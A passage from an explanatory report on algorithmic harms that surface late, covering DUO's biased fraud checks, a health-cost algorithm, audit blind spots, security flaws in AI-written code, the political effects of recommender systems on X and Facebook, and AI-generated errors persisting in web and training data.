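Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* notes that people who did commit fraud will also receive money. The government accepts this because it regards all the evidence from these checks as unlawfully obtained. Students do not have to prove, perhaps ten years later, where they were living. The approach also avoids much of the case-by-case work that has slowed the childcare compensation. But innocent students get no finding that they were innocent, and DUO itself is handling their claims, although some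 of these students doubted that it would be objective.

### An accurate score with the wrong target

A score can also be biased because of what it predicts. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* on a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs and used them to measure how ill the patient was. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses.

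Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one's care costs $10,000 a year and the other's costs $6,000 because the second patient has more difficulty getting treatment. An algorithm that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the second patient as less in need even if it predicts both costs perfectly, and an auditor who compares predicted with actual costs will find no error.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem when they compared patients with the same score and saw that the Black patients were considerably sicker. Correcting for this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call this failure "competently predicting the wrong thing". They want auditors to ask who chose a system's objective, who controls the system, who gains or loses from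 it, and who can contest its decisions. The first question would have mattered most here, because someone would have had to defend cost as a measure of need.

Audits have become part of regulation since 2019. New York City has required independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union's AI Act provides for checks on high-risk systems, though the EU has postponed those requirements. These rules make it more likely that someone will examine a system, but an audit that does not examine whether the system has the right objective could still miss a flaw like the one in the health algorithm.

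### Passing an audit and still discriminating

Even when a system has a sensible objective, the result of an audit can depend on whom the auditor counts. In 2019 DUO's algorithm couldn't score about 11,000 of some 50,000 students, often because it lacked data on how far they lived from their parents. About 71% of these unscored students had a non-European background. Algorithm Audit's counts imply that if the unscored students are included, 29% of students with a non-European background had a high-risk score, compared with 30% of everyone else, which makes the algorithm appear fair. Without the unscored students, the figures are 48% and 34%. The first result would have been misleading, since students with a non-European background were 3.6 times as likely to get a home visit as students of Dutch origin.

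The Stanford-led hiring study described earlier, in which pooled results hid gaps for individual jobs, shows the same problem on a larger scale. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that the researchers examined 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 positions, all screened by one company's tool. They applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, which is how discrimination is assessed under American employment law. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the tool failed the test for their group. About 40,000 more applications would have advanced if the tool had treated these groups like the most favoured one.

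Results split by position can also mislead. Some positions will have few applicants from a given group, and in some of these the group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate by chance alone. An auditor therefore needs the pooled results as well, and a single failed position is weaker evidence of bias than a pattern across many.

Access also determines what an auditor can find. Algorithm Audit needed group totals from the statistics office to measure DUO's bias, and even then could not study what happened during the visits. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the training data, the model file and the code of a machine-learning system that Rotterdam used to score people on welfare. With all three, an auditor can examine every input and test how changing one affects the score, instead of inferring this from past decisions.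 But the model file doesn't show what caseworkers do with a score, and most of the disparity at DUO arose at that stage.

Simple scoring rules may be exempt from the new requirements, because the AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Amnesty International says it is unclear whether an algorithm like DUO's would count as AI under the Act, even though governments use such algorithms to decide on public benefits.

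## Defects in AI-written code that surface later

DUO's score treated students unequally from the day it went into use, but a flaw in program code can sit in running software for years without harming anyone, then do all its damage within hours. The delay gives people a chance to find and fix the flaw before any harm begins.

### How a flaw can wait

Suppose a clinic has an AI assistant write the web page where patients view their invoices. In simplified form, the code does this:

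```
show_invoice(user, number):
    if user is not logged in: refuse
    return the invoice with that number
```

A clinic's programmer tests an AI-written page that gives patients their invoices. A logged-in patient gets her own invoice, and the page turns away a visitor who hasn't logged in, so the programmer puts it online. But the code never checks whether the invoice belongs to the person asking for it. The tests missed this because neither had one patient ask for another's invoice.

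Two years later, a patient mistypes an invoice number and sees a stranger's bill, or an attacker notices that the numbers are sequential and collects every bill. The flaw may also be harmless until the clinic changes something else. If only bookkeepers could log in at first, the missing check did no harm because they were allowed to see every invoice. It began to matter when the clinic gave patients accounts.

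Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of published flaws that AI-written code introduced, lists a program that let outsiders make themselves administrators and a chat plugin that treated an empty list of permitted users as permission for everyone. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, added to an open-source project. The command was not necessarily dangerous as written, but it would have become so if a later change had let outside input reach it. A developer removed the risk before that happened.

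### What withdrawing the model leaves in place

If the AI company withdraws the model that wrote the invoice page, the page will work exactly as before, because its code runs without the model.

The amount of flawed code can even grow after the model is withdrawn, because people copy it. The clinic's software supplier may sell the page to 40 other clinics, or a programmer may paste the function into another product. The same model may also have given other programmers the same answer. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the tracker, warns that an attacker who finds one such pattern can search thousands of projects for it. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and suggests that shared models spread them.

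A mistake that a model has written into many separate programs is probably harder to repair than a mistake in shared code. When many programs use the same library, its maintainers can fix the flaw once and send everyone the update. If forty companies each got the same bad function from a model, they have no common maintainer, and a warning about one company's program may never reach the other 39.

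Even publicly known flaws can take months to fix. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer et al., 2023) measured the time from the first public mention of a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) to the last related change in each affected project. The median was 34 days, but a flaw had a 20% chance of remaining unresolved after 150 days. The analysis excluded fixes made more than a year after publication, so the true delays are longer.

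### How long flaws live in human-written code

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) provides the best baseline. It covers 5,914 published vulnerabilities in 11 widely used open-source projects, with fixes up to about 2020, when AI assistants had written little or none of the code. The paper measures a flaw's lifetime from the change that introduced it to the change that fixed it. This differs slightly from the detection lag because it starts when the code enters the project and includes the time developers needed for the fix.

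The date of a mistake is usually harder to find than the date of its fix. A version control system stores every change to a project, or *commit*, with its date. The researchers looked up which earlier commits had last touched the lines that a fix altered and some lines next to new code. They then averaged the dates of those commits, weighting each by the number of lines it accounted for. If three lines date from January 2014 and one from January 2018, the estimated date of the mistake is January 2015.

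The researchers tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origin was already known. It overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days, which is tolerable for lifetimes of several years. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so the researchers report only averages over at least 20 flaws.

| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tcpdump | Records network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |
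| PHP | Programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PostgreSQL | Database | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark | Analyses network traffic | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| QEMU | Runs virtual computers | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| FFmpeg | Audio and video tools | 3.0 | 2.3 |
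| Chromium | Web browser, the basis of Chrome | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| All vulnerabilities | | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The flaws' lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve, as if developers found and fixed 22% of the remaining flaws every year, regardless of their age. On this curve, a flaw that has survived four years is no closer to discovery than a new one, and about 9% of flaws would last more than ten years. In the three projects with the most data, the type of flaw made no significant difference to its lifetime, so there is no sign that a missing permission check surfaces sooner than other mistakes.

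The average age of the flaws that developers fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it more likely that new flaws were arriving about as fast as developers fixed old ones than that developers were catching up. If they had been catching up, the proportion of young flaws should have shrunk, but the curve kept its shape. The true lifetimes are probably longer still, because the sample contains only flaws that someone has found (right truncation).

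People sometimes quote a different figure, 6.9 years, from the research organisation RAND. It measures the time from when someone privately discovers a flaw to when the flaw becomes public, so it leaves out the time before anyone knew. It is still longer than the 4.1 years above because RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept secret in order to exploit them. Neither figure includes the time users take to install a fix.

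### Flaws in AI-written code

Researchers studying AI-written code in real projects first have to establish which code an AI wrote. Most look for explicit marks. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) lists several, including settings folders that a coding tool leaves in a project and commit messages with lines such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". These marks are fairly reliable when present. Liu and colleagues checked 100 marked commits by hand and confirmed all 99 that they could still find. But many programmers use AI without leaving any mark, and they may work differently from those who leave one.

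The share of AI-written code with a security problem depends heavily on what the researchers counted.

| Source | Sample | Share with at least one security finding |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 AI commits in 6,299 projects | 1.7% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files credited to AI tools | 12.1% |
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | 675 proposed changes related to security | 15.4% |

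The low figure in the first row doesn't contradict the others, because a commit may change a single line while a file may hold hundreds. Over 90% of the files that Schreiber and Tippe (2025) studied in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* came from ChatGPT, so their result may not apply to newer coding agents. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that AI tools proposed, including some that the projects rejected.

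Laboratory tests give worse results. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models over a year, and that the share of secure answers stayed at 56%. This figure measures performance on Veracode's test tasks, not deployed code, so it doesn't show that 44% of AI-written software is insecure.

Liu and colleagues ran automatic code checkers on each project before and after every AI commit, then looked for the new warnings in the project's latest version. Of 464,900 issues, 22.7% were still there. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those over nine months old, which suggests that developers either fix such problems early or leave them in place. One AI commit from December 2024 added a web request with no time limit, which can make a program hang, and the request was still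 in the code when the study ended.

This survival rate is a poor guide to how long dangerous flaws stay hidden. About nine-tenths of the issues were "code smells", untidy code that makes a program harder to maintain. Automatic checkers can flag all of these issues on the day the code is written, so those that survive are neglected rather than hidden. The flaw in the clinic's invoice page might not trigger a warning, because each line in it is ordinary. AI-written code is also too new to show how long flaws can last. The number of AI commits in the study rose sharply only from mid-2025, and the data end in March 2026.

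Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar counts flaws serious enough for someone to publish. It starts with a security advisory, finds the fix, and traces the altered lines back to the commit that introduced the flaw, much as Alexopoulos and colleagues did. It then checks that commit for signs of any of 40 AI tools and has a language model judge whether the commit caused the flaw. By 24 March 2026 it had found 78 such cases in 46,831 advisories. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, so a fairer comparison is 78 out of about 11,200, or 0.7%.

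The true number is certainly higher. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao says it is probably five to ten times what the tracker detects. The main evidence is OpenClaw, an AI agent program with more than 300 advisories. AI appears to have written much of it, but most of the marks that would show this are gone, so the tracker could confirm only about 20 cases.

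Monthly cases of vulnerabilities in AI-generated code rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI-written code would explain the increase, but so would more searching or more tools that leave marks in the code they write. If AI-written flaws surface at the same pace as older human-written ones, only about a fifth will be found in their first year, so most of the flaws programmers accepted in 2025 would still be undiscovered.

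### Whether AI code is worse

*SWE-chat* (2026) comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. It ran the same security checker on commits from real users of coding agents. "Vibe-coded" commits, in which people leave the writing to the agent, added 0.47 security findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits that humans wrote alone and 0.15 for those that humans and AI wrote together.

Vibe coding produced almost four times as many findings per line, while joint work was nearly as clean as human work. Human attention may well matter more than who types the code, but people probably choose vibe coding for different tasks, such as quick web applications, which offer more opportunities for these mistakes. An experiment that randomly assigned the same tasks to each way of working would settle the question.

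The volume of code matters as well as the rate of findings. Liu and colleagues mention a project in which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. At the vibe-coding rate, that much code would contain about 235 findings. At the human rate, it would contain about 60, and a human team would take far longer to write it, leaving more time for review.

Wang and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to AI, attributing over 75% of known vulnerabilities to humans. But they used a detector that infers authorship from the code and was right only 72% of the time. Its scores imply that it misclassified about 29% of human-written test files as AI output. At that error rate, it would report a large AI share in a project with no AI-written code. The study's estimates of AI use in popular projects start at 25% for Java, which is below the detector's error rate. The human test files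 dated from 2008 to 2010, so the error rate on recent code may differ. Even with an accurate detector, the 75% figure would not show which kind of code is safer, because it is not a rate per line.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with human-written code because they doubted that anyone could still assemble a reliable sample of purely human code. Code that an AI agent writes with little human involvement probably has more security flaws per line than human-written code, but nobody has shown a clear difference for AI-assisted code in general.

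### AI tools that find old flaws

AI may also shorten the time that flaws stay hidden. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They write that since April, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also concludes that AI has measurably changed the pace of discovery.

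Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, raised similar hopes when they came into wide use around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected them to dig up a backlog of old flaws first, raising the average age of the flaws found, and then to catch new flaws quickly, lowering it. They saw neither effect in the Linux kernel. Fuzzers were still finding very old flaws there after years of use, including two that had been in the code for more than 13 years.

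There is reason to expect more from AI models than from fuzzers, which mostly detect crashes. The invoice page delivers the wrong person's bill without crashing or producing an error, but a model that can read the code may notice that a check is missing. Success would at first make the statistics look worse, because clearing out old flaws raises the average age of the flaws that developers fix.

Faster discovery also has to keep up with faster production of new flaws. In a steady state, the number of hidden flaws equals the number programmers add each year multiplied by the average time, in years, that a flaw stays hidden. If they add 1,000 a year and flaws stay hidden for an average of 4.1 years, there are 4,100 hidden flaws. If AI tools cut that time to a third but AI-written code triples the number of new flaws, there are still 4,100.

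Finding a flaw doesn't repair it either. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, and that a series of outages in November may have come from rushed patches. Once a flaw is published, attackers also know where to look on every computer without the fix. According to Poireault (2026), attackers had exploited just 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities as of July, which is reassuring but covers only the first few months of the surge.

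### What a code recall would need

A carmaker that finds a faulty brake can look up which cars have it and notify their owners. To recall faulty AI-written code the same way, someone would need to know which code a given model wrote and which products now contain it.

Marks in the version history can partly show which code an AI model wrote. If an AI company learned that one model often left out permission checks, project owners could search for that model's commits and review them. But a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" doesn't identify the version of the model, and anyone can delete it. The marks also make the more open tools look worse. According to Zhao, Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the tracker's cases partly because they leave the clearest signatures. A company that expects blame for marked code has a reason to stop marking it. Georgia Tech is developing a method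 that recognises AI authorship from the style of the code, but this is difficult, and Wang and colleagues' detector was only 72% accurate.

To answer the second question, software makers can keep a *software bill of materials*, a list of the outside components in a product and their versions. When a library turns out to be flawed, they can use the list to see at once which products need the update. But the list doesn't cover code that a model wrote directly into the product, such as the clinic's invoice function, because that code isn't a component with a name and a version number.

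Finding and fixing a known mistake may be more practical than recalling all of the model's output. A researcher who finds a recurring flaw can publish a search rule for it, and every software owner can run the rule on their own code, including private code that outsiders can't see. The rule also catches the same mistake in human-written code, and it works on AI-written code that isn't marked as such. But attackers can run the same rule on public code, and they only need to find one owner who hasn't run it. The approach also relies on owners making the effort, which may depend on whether product liability law makes them pay for the damage if they don't.

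## Effects of recommender systems found by later research

A recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos a person sees, can work as its engineers intended and still change its users' opinions or moods. Researchers can't find such an effect by searching the code, as they could a missing permission check, because it doesn't come from a coding mistake. They have to compare people who use the system with people who don't, which is difficult when almost everyone already uses it.

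### What a recommender system optimises

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms selects videos. When a user opens the app, the recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It predicts how long the user will watch each one and whether they will like or share it. It then weights these predictions according to the company's business goals, adds them up, and sends the user the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores.

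Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The same user has a 5% chance of liking an insulting post about a politician and an 8% chance of replying to it, so the insult scores 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. The insult ranks above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

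Researchers found a similar effect on Twitter, now called X. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the first ten posts that the algorithm chose for each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's choices contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said that these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm had chosen. But the study measured immediate reactions, which may fade within an hour.

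### Why outsiders can't easily measure the effects

Long-term effects are harder to measure because researchers lack a similar group of people whom the algorithm hasn't affected. Suppose an algorithm rewards anger so much that everybody starts writing angrier posts. A researcher then moves 1% of users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Those users still read angry posts, only in a different order, so the researcher may find no difference even if the algorithm has changed the whole platform. Comparing users with people who have never joined doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

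Platforms can run randomised tests on millions of users whenever they like, but outsiders usually need the platforms' permission to run them. Andrew Guess, a political scientist quoted in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), blames the lack of evidence partly on data being "locked up inside the platforms themselves".

### The experiment on X

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which included posts from accounts they didn't follow, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they did. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

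The researchers switched the algorithm on for about half of the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, and off for about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with participants who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
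| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the other results is. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group past about 5% of its members. People who got the algorithm were more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable (25%, compared with 20% of those who didn't get it) and 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

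The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3%. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones on both feeds, probably because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% Republicans. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement, if the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. The experiment can't distinguish that from a deliberate preference by X's owner.

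According to Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off had no effect because, while it was on, users had begun following accounts it showed them, especially those of conservative activists. A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts a user follows, so these activists' posts keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off.

Some direct evidence for this comes from a browser extension that recorded what participants would have seen on the chronological feed, whichever feed they were using. Among people who had switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have restored their old feed. But only 599 participants ran the extension at the end, and only a minority of them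 had started on the chronological feed.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other (*affective polarisation*). According to the University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. That is plausible, but the estimates were too close to zero to suggest that a slow shift was under way.

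### Why Meta's election study found no change

An earlier and larger experiment had suggested that feed algorithms have little political effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, and switched some of them to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

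This agrees with the X experiment, because Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off. Suppose a user followed 100 accounts before a platform introduced its algorithm, and has since followed ten more because of its recommendations. The user still follows all 110 after the algorithm is turned off. If an experiment compares such users with others who still have the algorithm, both groups follow accounts it recommended, so the experiment can't show what they would think if they had never found those accounts.

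Meta's result has other possible explanations. Less incivility could reduce polarisation while more political content could increase it, so these changes may have cancelled each other out. The algorithm also changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. For part of the study, the researchers were therefore comparing the chronological feed with an algorithm that restricted misinformation more than usual, and their paper did not report these changes.

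*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a related experiment from the same project, reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no change in any of eight measures of their attitudes. Academics had the final say over what the project published. But according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the academics' independence. Wagner nevertheless called the studies rigorous.

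### How lasting the effect on X is

Seven weeks without the algorithm may be too short for opinions to change back. The published estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 standard deviations for the combined attitudes of people who switched it off. If the algorithm had originally moved them by 0.12 standard deviations, the experiment rules out a full reversal within seven weeks, as well as any fading fast enough to halve the shift in less than about four months. But if the shift halved every year, it would shrink by only about 0.01 in seven weeks, too little for this experiment to detect, so the result doesn't show that the effect is permanent.

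That calculation assumes that the algorithm had affected both groups equally, but they had chosen their own starting feeds. The algorithm was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately rejected it. They were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. If the algorithm had never influenced the other 76%, there would have been no influence to reverse by switching it off.

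The experiment also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, which would show much more directly whether the effect lasts. Randomly assigning new users to a feed on the day they join would avoid self-selection too, but would probably require X's cooperation.

Even a permanent change of opinion is not necessarily a harm. Someone who has come to care more about inflation hasn't obviously suffered a wrongful setback in Smuha's sense. People who think the investigations into Trump were unjustified might even welcome the shift. The case for a societal harm is stronger, because one company can move many people's opinions without their knowledge, whichever direction it moves them. Until people agree that this is a harm, "late-discovered effect" is the more accurate term.

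Gauthier and colleagues published their results in February 2026, ten years after Twitter (now X) introduced its feed algorithm. The last 29 months of that delay came after the final survey, during analysis, writing and peer review. X can change its algorithm at any time, so the version the researchers tested may no longer exist.

### When the recommender keeps the effect

On X, the effect seems to persist partly because of the accounts people follow. A recommender's effect can also persist through what it has learned about its users. In spring 2022, a Chinese video platform tried to reduce late-night use with short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Luo and colleagues analysed 200,000 users, half of whom had been randomly assigned to have these clips scored higher between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost ended for each user after one clip, and the campaign lasted about a week.

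Night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the boost. Eight weeks after the campaign, it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group. Luo and colleagues think the clips revealed an interest in entertainment that the recommender had underestimated, and that the recommender then adjusted users' feeds. Recommendations did shift towards related categories such as games and anime, and the shift persisted after the boost ended.

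The effect is surprisingly large. Only about 18% of the group received a clip, so the result implies that night use almost doubled among people who saw one because of the boost. New habits may also explain some of the persistence, because users became more likely to watch the videos they were offered in almost every category. Still, the experiment shows that removing a change to a recommender doesn't necessarily return the system to its earlier state.

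The two kinds of persistence need different repairs. A company can delete what a recommender has learned about a user, but that leaves the user's list of followed accounts intact. The company could also show users which accounts they began following because of a recommendation and let them remove those accounts. Neither step would directly change the opinions and habits users have already formed. If those count as harm, they are part of the residual harm.

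### Changing the ranking instead of switching it off

In experiments, changing the ranking has had more success than switching to a chronological feed. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of US volunteers in summer 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, the extension moved posts with at least four of these features down in some people's feeds and added more such posts to other people's. In total, 1,256 people, including control groups, completed the study, which was published in *Science* in 2025.

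People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. Anger and sadness changed in surveys inside the feed but not in the survey after the experiment. That survey came just after the week ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

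This result casts some doubt on the idea that existing users no longer respond to changes in their feed. A chronological feed still shows hostile posts from followed accounts, whereas the extension moved hostile posts down regardless of who wrote them. That may be why the extension affected polarisation when switching the algorithm off did not.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Across 9,386 adults, the rankings reduced polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. They had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The polarisation result was significant at the usual 5% level, but the study had ten main outcomes. With ten independent tests and no real effects, at least one would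 be significant by chance about 40% of the time. However, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction. The browser extension that changed the feeds also worked only on desktop computers, so changing them on phones as well might have had a larger effect.

Effects on a whole platform may also differ from effects on individuals. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello built a simulation based on Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022 (*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, 2026). In the simulation, giving everyone a chronological feed spread their attention across more accounts and made audiences overlap more. An experiment that surveys individuals about their attitudes would miss such a change. But simulated users can retweet only accounts they had retweeted the month before, so the simulation can't reproduce how X's algorithm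 led people to new accounts.

### Young people's mental health

These experiments provide little evidence about teenagers. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 on average, and Stray and colleagues studied only adults. The better causal evidence on young people is about whole platforms rather than feed algorithms.

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared US colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. The site had no algorithmically ranked feed during that rollout, so a recommender can't explain the result. A more likely cause is students comparing themselves with each other, which shutting down the feed algorithm alone might not prevent.

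Another part of Meta's 2020 project paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 that this improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, but this finding was exploratory. Even with average effects this small, a few people could still be seriously harmed.

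Researchers disagree about how much social media has contributed to the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause. The psychologist Candice Odgers replies that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that young people who are already struggling may use social media more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The evidence of harm to some young people seems strong enough to take seriously, but it doesn't seem to justify attributing the national rise in depression to recommender systems.

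In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed a 2019 internal Meta presentation, which stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had such issues, and that teenagers with other problems more often said that Instagram helped. Both the finding and the reply relied on teenagers' own accounts, so neither established what Instagram had caused. The disputed 2020 study with Nielsen at least had people stop using Facebook, but it too tested the whole platform rather than its recommender system alone.

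An experiment that randomly assigned teenagers to different feed algorithms and followed them for a year or more would come much closer to an answer. Platforms already use randomised tests to find which rankings keep people coming back, so they have the means to run this experiment.

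## AI-generated content that stays on the web and in training data

Text written by a language model can stay online after the model is shut down. Suppose a gardening site publishes a chatbot's article that wrongly calls a houseplant harmless to cats. Two other sites copy the sentence. Search engines index all three pages, and a pet blog cites one. A year later, a crawler collects the pages for an archive that AI developers use, and a new model trained on the archive learns the claim.

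Once a chatbot's false claim has spread to websites, search results and a new model's training data, withdrawing the chatbot would not remove it. Site owners, search companies and the new model's developer would each have to correct their own copies, and they may not know about each other's.

### A nonsense phrase and where it went

Most false claims are hard to trace into training data because they look like any other sentence. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is easier to trace because no such technique exists. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, followed it from old journals into language models. The table combines their findings with dates from Retraction Watch (2025) and the models' release years.

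| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950s | A journal prints two papers in columns, with "vegetative" in one column and "electron" in the next |
| Decades later | Scanning software reads across the columns and joins the words |
| 2017 and 2019 | Two Iranian papers use the phrase, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3, which has learned the phrase |
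| November 2022 | A Russian chemist points out the phrase in a new paper |
| 2024 | Springer Nature retracts that paper; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 come out and still produce the phrase |
| April 2025 | Google Scholar lists 22 papers containing it |

Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Based on what is known about the models' training data, the most likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

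The original mistakes came from a scanner and a translation, so the case doesn't prove that an AI error outlasted the model that made it. GPT-4o may have learned the phrase from the same old pages as GPT-3, rather than from GPT-3's output. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fake papers, told Retraction Watch he suspects that AI-written text spread the phrase between papers, but he offered this only as a theory. The test shows that the models had stored the phrase, but it didn't measure how often they would use it in ordinary answers.

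Still, the phrase persisted through several generations of models, so retiring GPT-3 would not have removed it. Evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase was published nearly five years after the model's release. A wrong drug dose would look less odd and could easily take longer to find.

### How much of the web is AI-generated

Four recent studies estimate the share of web text that AI wrote or substantially edited, using software that recognises typical AI wording.

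- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages new to the Internet Archive each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They ran the longest paragraph of each page through a commercial detector, Pangram.
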